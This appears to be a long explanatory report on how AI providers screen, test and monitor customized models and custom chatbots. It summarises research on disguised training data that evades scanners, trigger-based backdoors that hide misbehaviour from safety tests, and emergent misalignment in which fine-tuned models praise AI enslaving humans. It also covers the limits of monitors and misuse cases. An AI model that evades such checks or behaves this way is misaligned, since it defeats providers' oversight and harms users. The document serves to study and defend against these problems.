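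The effect also depends on where users go. A customer who switches from OpenAI to Amazon or Microsoft is still using a hosted service, even if the model has open weights. But if closing a well-monitored service mostly leads attackers to train models on their own hardware, it could make them harder to catch.

### What customers lose, and what prompting can replace

OpenAI lists four advantages of fine-tuning over prompting alone. A customer can train the model on more examples than fit in a prompt, use shorter prompts, avoid including sensitive examples in every request, and get a small, fast model to do one task well enough to replace a larger one.

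The advantage of shorter prompts has shrunk because prompts have become much cheaper. In 2024 OpenAI charged $3.75 per million input tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4o. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10, according to OpenAI, or $0.01 for repeated text that OpenAI's system has stored. Suppose a task needs a 5,000-token prompt and fine-tuning cuts this by 80%, as it did at Indeed. The input for 1,000 requests then costs $3.75 with the fine-tuned GPT-4o. With Luna and the full-length prompt, it costs $0.50, or about $0.14 plus a storage charge if the system has stored the 4,000 tokens of standing instructions.

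This comparison somewhat overstates Luna's advantage, because customers who cared about cost would have fine-tuned a smaller model than GPT-4o. Luna also reasons before answering by default, which Digital Matters warns can raise costs, slow replies and break older software. Still, OpenAI's claim that prompting is now cheaper is probably true for many of its customers.

Classifiers, such as the moderation company's, may also work without custom training. In October 2026 OpenAI released the Decisions API, which uses Luna to answer set questions about a text or image in a fixed format, ten times faster than OpenAI's standard interface. The moderation company could put its content policy in the prompt and ask whether each post breaks it. It would no longer need to upload a file full of violent threats, which a scanner might reject by mistake. It would have to test whether the answers are as accurate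 as those of a model trained on thousands of its own decisions.

Other uses are harder to replace. A prompt can describe a good answer, but it can't replace the trial and error of reinforcement fine-tuning. Instructions also don't always produce consistent behavior. A customer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters writes in another forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, that prompting and retrieval aren't enough for a stable personality.

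Specialized fields and languages may be a similar case. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its staff had helped SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, fine-tune GPT-4 for customer service in Korean, and that the model became 33% better at recognizing what callers wanted. A 2026 model with a good prompt might do just as well, but the result doesn't show whether it would, because the fine-tuned model was compared with GPT-4. OpenAI provided this help through a separate program for large customers. Its closure notices concern the self-serve platform and give no end date for that program, so companies with the largest budgets may have lost less than others.

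Customers also lose work they have already done. In the forum thread on the closure, one customer asked whether the money and computing spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. Some of it had, because the customer can't take the tuned weights to another provider, only the training examples, and would have to train a new model with them.

It isn't clear how many customers are in this position, because OpenAI's notices don't include the number of organizations that lost access at each stage, and nobody has published data on where they went. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss thinks a few specialist companies train models more than ever, while everyone else now leaves the model unchanged and improves the prompts and tools around it. If so, most legitimate customers lost little, and those who lost the most have the skills to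 train open-weight models themselves. But this is Voss's impression, and Sawers was writing for another company that sells monitoring tools.

Even less is known about the malicious users. OpenAI could count the former fine-tuning customers who still pay for its other models, but it can't track those who left. Amazon and Microsoft can see who arrives but may not know why. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it at home is counted as one more download, like the students, hobbyists and companies who do the same for ordinary reasons.

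## Screening training data and testing the finished model

Customers who still have access to a hosted fine-tuning service usually face two automated checks. The provider scans the training file before the job starts and tests the finished model before the customer can use it. Testing the model can reveal problems that no scan of the file would, but it can also miss some.

### Microsoft's two checks, step by step

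Microsoft describes both checks in its documentation for Azure, the cloud service that includes Foundry. Azure scans the customer's training file during import for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Microsoft's content filters grade text in these categories as safe, low, medium or high in severity. If the scan of training data finds harmful content above a fixed severity level, the job fails, and the customer gets a message that lists the categories and ends "Please fix the data and try again." Microsoft does not charge for the failed job.

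If the file passes, Azure trains the model and then simulates a conversation with it to measure its risk with Azure's standard tools. According to Microsoft, Foundry's safety evaluations use one GPT-4o model to attack the system being tested and a second to rate the risk in the answers from very low to high. If a fine-tuned model gives too many harmful answers in any category, the customer can't deploy it. Microsoft again tells the customer which categories failed and does not charge for the training run.

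Customers can't change the thresholds of either check, even if Microsoft has allowed them to loosen the filters on their running models.

Testing the finished model is especially important for reinforcement fine-tuning, because the grader defines part of what the customer is training the model to do. Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models to the available graders in April. Its safety guide describes a scan of the training data and a test of the finished model, but no check on the grader.

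The four categories also leave large gaps. A model trained to write convincing fake invoices might never produce violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content, so it could pass both checks without any attempt at disguise.

### OpenAI's longer list

OpenAI would have a better chance of catching the invoice model, because it tests finished models in 13 categories, including advice on how to commit illegal acts. Other categories cover propaganda, sensitive data, sexual content involving minors, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and lists the failed categories in the job's record. It suggests customers use the list to decide what to change before retraining.

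That feedback helps a legitimate customer whose model fails by accident, but it could also help an attacker work out which part of a file to change, particularly on Azure, where failed attempts are free. Disclosing category names but not the individual test questions is a reasonable compromise.

A customer's job log in the forum post *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model for about 47 minutes and then started testing it. The test broke down three times because of an internal error and the job failed, so the customer got no model even though nobody had found anything wrong with it.

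The safety section of OpenAI's fine-tuning guide still described these checks after the company closed the platform to new customers in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company checks all fine-tuned models.

### Two complaints about false rejections

Azure's first check flagged data from Ayala, the customer with the violence classifier. The error message was about the validation file and included the reason "violence (70)," where 70 is apparently the number of flagged examples. A validation file contains examples set aside for the provider to measure how well training is going. The model doesn't normally learn from them, so Azure seems to have stopped the job over examples that would not have changed the model's weights, though the training file presumably contained similar ones.

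Ayala's case also shows why the order of the checks matters. Azure scans the training data first, and that scan can end the job by itself, so Azure never tested the model. A classifier that can only answer "violent" or "not violent" would probably have done well in a simulated conversation.

The second complaint concerns OpenAI's model test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into a plan for analyzing it. The model failed the safety test. The customer then retrained with the same settings on an earlier dataset that had produced a passing model, and the new model failed too. Someone replied, without explaining what had gone wrong, that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. This suggests that the fault was OpenAI's.

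These two anecdotes come from people who had a reason to complain, and neither company has published a false rejection rate that would show how common such cases are. They still show that customers have trouble predicting the outcome. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports running a rejected file through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very strict setting, which flagged nothing. OpenAI had also accepted the same file for training GPT-3.5, so it may apply different standards to different models.

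### Why scanning examples one at a time has a ceiling

Suppose a bank has refused loans to almost everyone from one neighborhood, and it fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its past decisions. The model learns to do the same. Each example gives an applicant's details and a plausible reason for the decision, and none is objectionable by itself, so a reviewer would have to compare the examples to notice the pattern.

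A scanner that scores examples separately can't make that comparison. It gives each example *x* a harm score *s*(*x*) and rejects the file if too many scores exceed a threshold *t*. If every example scores below *t*, the scanner flags none of them, whatever the model would learn from them in combination.

The provider could lower the threshold *t* until the file fails, but then legitimate files with similar examples would fail too. A more accurate scorer couldn't remove this limit, because each loan decision is harmless when read alone and is already scored correctly.

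The same limit applies to deliberate misuse. In work for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) got past the detection systems of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They concluded in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that defenses that check samples individually are "fundamentally limited."

Even comparing the examples wouldn't show whether the woman in the 20 photographs agreed. A provider can learn that only by asking for evidence of consent.

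### A detector for disguised data

Some attackers disguise harmful training examples so that a scanner doesn't flag them but the model still learns from them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a detector that monitors the finished model while the customer uses it, without examining the training file. The detector reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a request. The model has to decode a disguised request to be useful to the attacker, so signs of the request's meaning may appear in the activations even though they don't appear in the text.

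The detector is a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the request is harmful. The provider sets the probability threshold for blocking. The probe needs activations from only one of the model's many layers, so it adds little to the cost of running the model.

The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the datasets in their benchmark. Six datasets represent ordinary uses, such as answering general questions and predicting what proteins do, and one of these is also split into 57 academic subjects. Another seven contain harmful material, each disguised in a different way. They trained the probe on examples of four disguises. Of the other three, two were variants of a kind used in training, and one was a new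 kind.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught, four known disguises | Harmful requests caught, three unseen disguises | Correct verdicts on ordinary fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8–99.5% | 99.6–100% |
| The fine-tuned model judging requests itself | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% | 86.0–99.9% |
| A separate leading AI model | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |

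The ranges cover the different datasets. A filter that reads text for harmful content was useless against the disguises. Leading AI models did well against most disguises but poorly against others, even though the researchers had told them to watch for disguised content. The probe did well throughout, but it needed some disguised examples in its training data. When the researchers trained it only on undisguised examples, it did poorly against disguises, and adding even one family of disguises greatly improved its performance.

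The last column is an imperfect measure of false alarms because the benchmark also puts openly harmful requests to the ordinary models. The researchers describe the probe's false-alarm rates as "low to moderate." They tested the malicious models only with harmful requests, so the probe may be reacting partly to the disguise rather than the harm. That would be a problem for a legitimate customer whose data uses unusual notation. The protein datasets are somewhat reassuring because they don't look much like ordinary English either.

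A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not test the probe against attackers trying to evade it, or against the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues developed. Attackers who know that a provider uses a probe could look for training data that leaves different traces. The near-perfect scores show that the probe can detect the disguises in the benchmark, but not how long it would remain effective once attackers adapted.

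In practice, the probe also couldn't react until a user sent a disguised request. The probe would be a useful addition to the checks on data and finished models, but it can't replace either.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Harmful training data can get past a scanner, but a finished model can also be unsafe when its training data contained nothing harmful.

In a study summarized in a Stanford HAI policy brief, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on ten harmful examples. This overrode many of the models' safeguards and cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. A data scan should catch a file like that. But training on popular, harmless datasets also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, though the effect was smaller, and those datasets contain nothing a scan should reject.

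Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at the National Research Council Canada ran a more detailed test in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, on versions of two widely used sets of general questions and answers that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the order of the examples. They then gave each trained model 440 unsafe requests, and another AI model judged whether it had complied.

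Compliance rose substantially in every case. The researchers then trained the Meta model on the same datasets, but with the answers replaced by ones it had written itself. This did far less damage. The main cause therefore seems to be material that was new to the model, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusals are so fragile. According to the review in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the model's weights. Either would make the safety training easy to disturb by accident. For example, if a model has learned to begin its answers to dangerous questions with an apology, training it to get straight to the point might remove the refusal along with the apology.

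*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, after harmless fine-tuning, models that process sound could still detect harmful requests internally but refused fewer of them.

Besides stopping attackers, testing the model can show an honest company that its customer-service assistant has become easier to misuse. Microsoft recommends that anyone who adapts a model test its safety as well as its performance, because a small amount of data can change a model's safety without harming its performance. A company that checks only how well the assistant answers customers' questions would miss the change.

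Such tests are noisy. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, the same model, data and settings produced a compliance rate of either 73% or 82%, depending on the random seed. Results also varied when they repeated the test on a single model. If a provider blocked every model above 78%, a customer could fail the test and later pass it with the same file. The customer in the OpenAI thread had kept the seed constant, so the seed can't explain that reversal. But a provider with a strict cutoff should expect some reversals like it.

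Averaging repeated tests would reduce testing noise but wouldn't remove the differences between training runs, which are real differences between models.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that seem unrelated to the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time in tests.

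The model also started giving disturbing answers to ordinary questions about other subjects. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology. The researchers repeatedly asked it eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A second AI model rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. Before this training, GPT-4o never answered these questions in misaligned ways, meaning ways at odds with what its developers intended. Afterward, it did so about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time.

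The researchers first reported this effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. To find its cause, they trained other models for comparison. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class on computer security. The researchers concluded that the effect probably came from the apparent intent behind the answers, since secretly giving someone dangerous code implies bad intentions in a way that supplying it for a lesson does not.

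The two insecure-code datasets contain the same code and differ only in the requests, yet training on one produces a broadly misaligned model and training on the other doesn't. A scanner that looks for dangerous code would treat both datasets alike, and one that looks for violence, sex, hate and self-harm would probably pass both.

Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that misalignment reached 40% in those experiments. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a separate test with financial data, in which the misalignment rate for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0% to 40.7%.

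Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it "considerably more brittle" than earlier work had implied, because the results depended heavily on minor features of the data, such as answer length. These findings are compatible, since the effect appears in many models but its size in any particular one is hard to predict. Its cause remains contested.

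It's also unclear how often this happens to real customers. Most of the experiments used data that an AI model had at least partly written for the purpose, and nearly all the examples in it were bad. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples before the effect appeared. A few faulty answers in a company's training data probably pose little risk, though the risk might be greater for a company that trains a model on thousands of examples of bad advice, perhaps to help its staff recognize it.

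### What a fixed list of harms misses

A model test can catch problems like these only if it includes the right questions. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically continued to refuse openly harmful requests but gave their worst answers to innocent questions. A test that counts refusals could therefore pass a model that sometimes recommends violence to a user who says they are bored. Models trained specifically to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misbehavior. A provider has to test both for compliance with harmful requests and for harmful answers to innocent questions.

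Test results also depend on the format of the questions. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in a form that resembled the training data, such as computer code, including from some models that had seemed fine under ordinary questioning. They also trained models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the request. A provider that doesn't know the trigger could ask thousands of standard questions without seeing anything wrong.

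Even when a test finds a problem, a single overall rate can hide what kind it is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied across questions, so a short list of questions could miss the worst areas or cover almost nothing else. They could partly predict from the original model's activations how well the fine-tuned model would do on particular questions, which might eventually help providers choose what to ask. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes a broader benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behavior before and after training. It also compares each harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart. This separates the changes caused by the customer's data from faults the original model already had, for which the customer arguably shouldn't be blamed.

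Another approach is to tailor the test to the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to investigate a fine-tuned model before deployment. This auditing agent could read the training file, question both the original and fine-tuned versions of the model, and run a standard list of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt that list to what it found in the file. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

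The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. They had trained all of them through OpenAI's service, and the malicious ones had evaded its existing defenses. The researchers chose these attacks because they could evade those defenses, so the test doesn't measure the share of attacks that OpenAI normally stops.

| What the agent could use | Malicious models detected, no false alarms | Detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, 5% false alarms |
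|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions to both models, standard list | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions to both models, adapted list | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the standard list alone caught fewer than one in five malicious models, because many of them behaved well unless someone questioned them in the way the attacker intended. Reading the training data helped the agent work out which questions might expose them. Combining all the tools nearly tripled the detection rate.

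These figures rest on a small sample, however. The test used five harmless models with 20 audits each, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. When the researchers allowed none, the detection rate with all tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Five harmless models are also too few to predict how the agent would treat thousands of real customers. Because malicious jobs are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate could mean that most alarms are false. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still frequently evade the agent. When the agent had access only to the data and the models, combining the results of ten audits raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%, but a provider would have to pay for at least ten audits of every job.

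These results are also a reason not to multiply the miss rates of the two checks. A data scan and a model test that each miss 20% of malicious jobs would together let through only 4% if they failed independently. But an attacker who takes care to disguise the data may also train the model to behave well in an ordinary test, and then most of the jobs that pass the first check will pass the second. Adding a second check also increases false rejections. If each check wrongly stops 2% of the legitimate jobs that reach it, the two together will reject almost 4% of legitimate jobs.

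### Blocking or repairing a weakened model

Some of the agent's false alarms were arguably justified. One of the harmless models had been trained on text in Kashmiri, a language with little available training data. It occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues counted a high risk score for this model as an error because nobody had intended any harm. A provider that cares about what the model can do, rather than why the customer trained it, might reasonably count the same score as a correct detection.

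Blocking the model would still be hard on the customer, who has no harmful examples to remove. Microsoft's standard advice after a failed model test is to review the training data and resubmit the job, which doesn't help much here. The provider could instead try to repair the model, for example by mixing safety examples into the customer's data or continuing training on harmless examples afterward. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that a fairly small number of such examples can notably reduce emergent misalignment, even if they come from an unrelated field.

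That evidence may be too optimistic. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples also seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers corrected for this, the effect was less dramatic, and the models could alternate between good and bad behavior as training continued. Providers can also adjust a model's activations while it runs. In the experiment with financial data, this cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The original model had given no misaligned answers, so a provider with a strict threshold would presumably still have to block the repaired one.

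## Monitoring hosted models and acting against accounts

A customized model that passes the provider's checks still runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can keep watching it. The model trained to write fake invoices might pass a scan for violence and sex, but it is easier to recognize once a customer uses it to produce hundreds of invoices a day in the names of real companies.

### From the usage policy to a ban

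Providers enforce a usage policy, the rules that customers accept when they sign up. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company enforces its policy. Automated classifiers, some based on machine learning and some on fixed rules, flag content that might break the policy. Human reviewers check whether the classifiers are blocking the right content and study how people use the models. OpenAI also investigates unusual traffic to find new kinds of abuse. If a customer keeps sending prohibited requests, OpenAI may warn them, suspend the account temporarily or, in severe cases, ban it.

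A classifier can read real requests together with the model's answers, neither of which exists yet when training data is scanned. This could help the content-moderation company, whose requests are full of violent threats but whose model answers only "remove" or "keep." A classifier that reads just the requests would flag the company constantly, while one that also reads the answers has a good chance of not flagging it.

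Reviewing a whole account reveals repetition and scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a network of fake dating apps whose operators used Claude to keep up conversations as thousands of invented people. A reviewer who saw those messages one at a time would presumably take most of them for ordinary flirting.

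Human investigators can add information from outside the service. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who is responsible. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve detection.

A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account in the Central African Republic. Most of its output looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic concluded that the account belonged to a covert operation directed by the Russian state, which a scan of the text alone would probably not have revealed.

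A classifier can block an answer before the customer sees it. Review and investigation are slower, and the model has usually answered many requests by the time a reviewer notices a pattern or an investigator identifies a culprit.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have caught

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024, and Anthropic publishes similar ones. Fraud, hacking and covert political influence come up repeatedly.

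In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described two operations, apparently from China, that involved surveillance and anti-American content. The ten cases in the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) included a likely scam from Cambodia that offered fake online work, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered romance scams and four covert influence operations. The cases in an August 2025 report by Anthropic (2025) included a romance-scam chatbot and an online store for stolen payment cards.

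Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned other accounts in that period, but only these had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques.

The September 2026 report gives the most detail on how far the operations had got.

| Operation | What it had done by the time Anthropic reported on it |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage, mainly against Ukraine and European governments | Targeted more than 20 organizations and took mail records from at least eight |
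| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, and data belonging to about 200 clients of another |
| Chinese-speaking hacking group | Targeted about 50 organizations and took student data from an education company |
| French-speaking activist hacker | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| French advertising agency producing political stories | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with little sign of real readers |
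| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Broadcast daily on FM radio |

In the hacking cases, Anthropic banned the accounts after serious damage had been done. It did better against influence operations because it can see people planning a campaign and writing the material, whereas a social network usually sees only the posts. It stopped the advertising agency before the fake sites had built an audience. However, Anthropic notes that influence operations often fail to reach real people, so the bans may account for only part of this success.

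The number of banned accounts says little about the harm behind them. Anthropic traced all 70 fake news sites to one account.

Some attackers didn't need their own accounts. The activist hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to a service. Banning the account in such a case would punish the business whose keys were stolen.

The customization in these cases mostly took the form of reusable instructions. The Russian espionage group ran much of its work through "skills," which are files of instructions for Claude to follow when carrying out a task, and its human operators intervened mainly to edit them. Some influence operations reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. These cases are therefore closer to custom chatbots than to fine-tuned models. Anthropic has let customers fine-tune only one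 small, old model, so its reports are a poor test of whether monitoring catches misuse of fine-tuned models. OpenAI is better placed to test this because its customers had fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models by 2024.

The companies' reports don't show how much misuse they missed, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical. Apart from one case of copying by a competitor, Anthropic found none of this misuse on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and it points to their stronger safeguards against hacking. Those safeguards may well have worked, but some misuse of these models may also have gone undetected.

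A ban also applies only at the company that imposes it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the summary of its February report, notes that the people behind these operations may use different AI models at different stages. The two Chinese operations from early 2025 apparently also used, or tried to use, another American company's models. Losing one account might slow such a group without stopping it.

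### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's store

Custom chatbots, which OpenAI calls GPTs, are the closest thing to a public test of policing what users build. People created more than three million within about two months of the feature's launch in November 2023, and could publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI used software and human reviewers to check chatbots before publication, and asked users to report bad ones. Outsiders can't see a chatbot's instructions, but they can read its description and talk to it.

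Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 of these chatbots. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend," "hacking" and "homework," which correspond to OpenAI's rules against romantic companions, violations of privacy and academic dishonesty. An AI model used each chatbot's description to write five direct requests for the chatbot to break the relevant rule. GPT-4o then judged the answers, and its verdicts matched a person's on about 97.5% of the 40 answers the researchers checked.

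In one study, 58.7% of the chatbots broke the rules at least once. The rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

These figures don't describe the store as a whole, because the researchers searched for chatbots on sensitive subjects. The test was also strict, since one bad answer out of five was enough to fail. If each answer independently had a 16% chance of breaking the rules, about 58% of chatbots would fail. But the researchers used only direct requests and short exchanges, so some chatbots that passed might break the rules in a longer conversation.

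Rodriguez and colleagues put the same requests to GPT-4 and GPT-4o without any customization to find out whether the builders were responsible for the failures. They could repeat 688 of the 782 tests. Custom chatbots had failed 382 of these, and plain GPT-4 failed 348 of the same 382, or 91%. It passed the other 34, but failed 14 tests that the custom chatbots had passed. Customization therefore seems to make prohibited answers somewhat more likely, but most of them come from the underlying model.

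Removing individual chatbots would probably do very little to stop students from cheating on homework. One popular chatbot, which its builder advertised as a tool for searching and summarizing documents, wrote a complete university essay when asked, though the builder had apparently done nothing to encourage this. If OpenAI removed that chatbot, a student could get the same essay from ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to change the underlying model or accept that its rule against academic dishonesty is largely unenforceable.

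For romantic chatbots, comparing the custom version with the underlying model understates the builder's responsibility. OpenAI's rule prohibited chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship." GPT-4 may respond affectionately when asked, but it isn't dedicated to that purpose. Someone who publishes an AI girlfriend breaks the rule by choosing that purpose, whatever the underlying model would do. Some of these chatbots also advertised similar services on other websites, which the plain models never did.

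Other audits judged chatbots by their builders' stated intentions and found much less misuse. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen et al., 2025) searched the store every two weeks for each of 10,000 common English words and collected 755,297 chatbots. An AI model scored their names, descriptions and suggested opening questions for signs of misuse. Two researchers checked the 3,166 chatbots with high scores and agreed that 2,051 of them, about 0.27% of all those collected, openly broke OpenAI's rules.

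| Audit | Chatbots examined | What counted as a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782, chosen by keyword | At least one prohibited answer to five requests | 58.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 | Openly prohibited purpose, confirmed by two people | 0.27% |

The second figure leaves out builders who hide what their chatbot is for, so it isn't the true rate of misuse either. In a separate search, Shen and colleagues found 446 chatbots that displayed links to domains flagged by security scanners, mostly for phishing or malware. Some were presented as legitimate services, such as trading platforms, and had passed OpenAI's review.

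Earlier work falls between these extremes. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), researchers reviewed 1,000 chatbots by hand and, by Shen and colleagues' count, found eight that broke the rules. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) reports malicious intent in 3.19% of the GPT Store chatbots it analyzed, compared with 20.32% on Poe and 54.28% on FlowGPT, two other sites for sharing chatbots. OpenAI's review may have lowered the GPT Store's figure, but the sites also attract different builders and disclose different amounts of information. The figure for a fourth site, Coze, was 0%, partly because the researchers could obtain the instructions for only 1,491 of its 51,918 chatbots.

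*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) tested 14,904 custom chatbots and found that over 95% lack adequate security. This often-quoted figure measures how easily a user can manipulate a chatbot, and gives almost no evidence of whether the builder broke a rule.

Even the 2,051 open violations varied widely in seriousness. Shen and colleagues counted 148 chatbots related to malware, 156 related to physical harm such as weapons, and 338 related to economic harm, a category in which sports betting was prominent. The most popular chatbot on their list, with 300,000 conversations, rewrote AI-generated text to evade detection software. A store that removed all of these chatbots would have a high removal count, but much of it would consist of fairly minor offenses.

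### Finding violations and removing them

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 of these chatbots to OpenAI on September 11, 2024, and two weeks later OpenAI had removed 1,316 of them, or 73%. This was the largest removal of misused chatbots in their data, which suggests that OpenAI's own searches had been finding far fewer.

Rodriguez and colleagues had less success. OpenAI replied to their report after five days and expressed interest, but asked them to submit each chatbot separately through a public form, which they considered unworkable for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the chatbots had disappeared. The difference may be partly due to the evidence. A chatbot with a prohibited purpose in its title is easier to judge than one that wrote an essay on request, as ChatGPT does every day.

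OpenAI could search more thoroughly at little expense. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the test requests and judging the answers for all 782 chatbots. At that rate, testing all 755,297 chatbots in the other study would cost less than $10,000, plus the cost of running the chatbots. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of human review costs about $1.25 per chatbot, or roughly $940,000 for the same number.

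Automated removal would produce many mistakes, however. Shen and colleagues' software flagged 3,166 chatbots, but at least one of the two reviewers did not find a violation in 1,115 of them. If OpenAI had removed everything the software flagged, about a third of the removals would have been doubtful. The software has trouble, for example, telling a chatbot that detects fake news from one that writes it, because their descriptions use much the same words. Having people check only the flagged chatbots is feasible, since there are a few thousand of them rather than hundreds of thousands.

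Shen and colleagues found only five builders who created a new version of a chatbot after OpenAI had removed the first. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers treated each account as a separate person and would have missed anyone who returned under a new account. About 92% of the 1,634 builders on their list had made just one misused chatbot, though one had made 97 in four hours. Removal may be enough to stop the many builders who were only experimenting.

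None of these audits shows what share of prohibited chatbots gets past OpenAI's review before publication, because the store contains only chatbots that passed. To calculate that share, researchers would need OpenAI to publish the number of prohibited chatbots it rejected.

### Distillation and the return of banned users

Other users come back repeatedly. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation of likely Russian origin that resumed using ChatGPT after OpenAI acted against it. The best-documented examples involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

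Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a common and legitimate technique that AI companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Anthropic and others forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Prohibited distillation is a form of customization that the provider doesn't see, because the model being trained belongs to someone else and runs on someone else's computers. The provider unknowingly supplies the training data.

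A single request rarely reveals a distillation attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a user asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of ordinary customers might write something similar, but the request becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A reviewer who looked at one account might still miss the pattern, so Anthropic compares accounts for signs such as shared payment methods, similar timing and related internet addresses.

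In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. The companies used resellers that controlled large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at the same time. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

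The practice continued despite publicity and bans. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including all three from the February report.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
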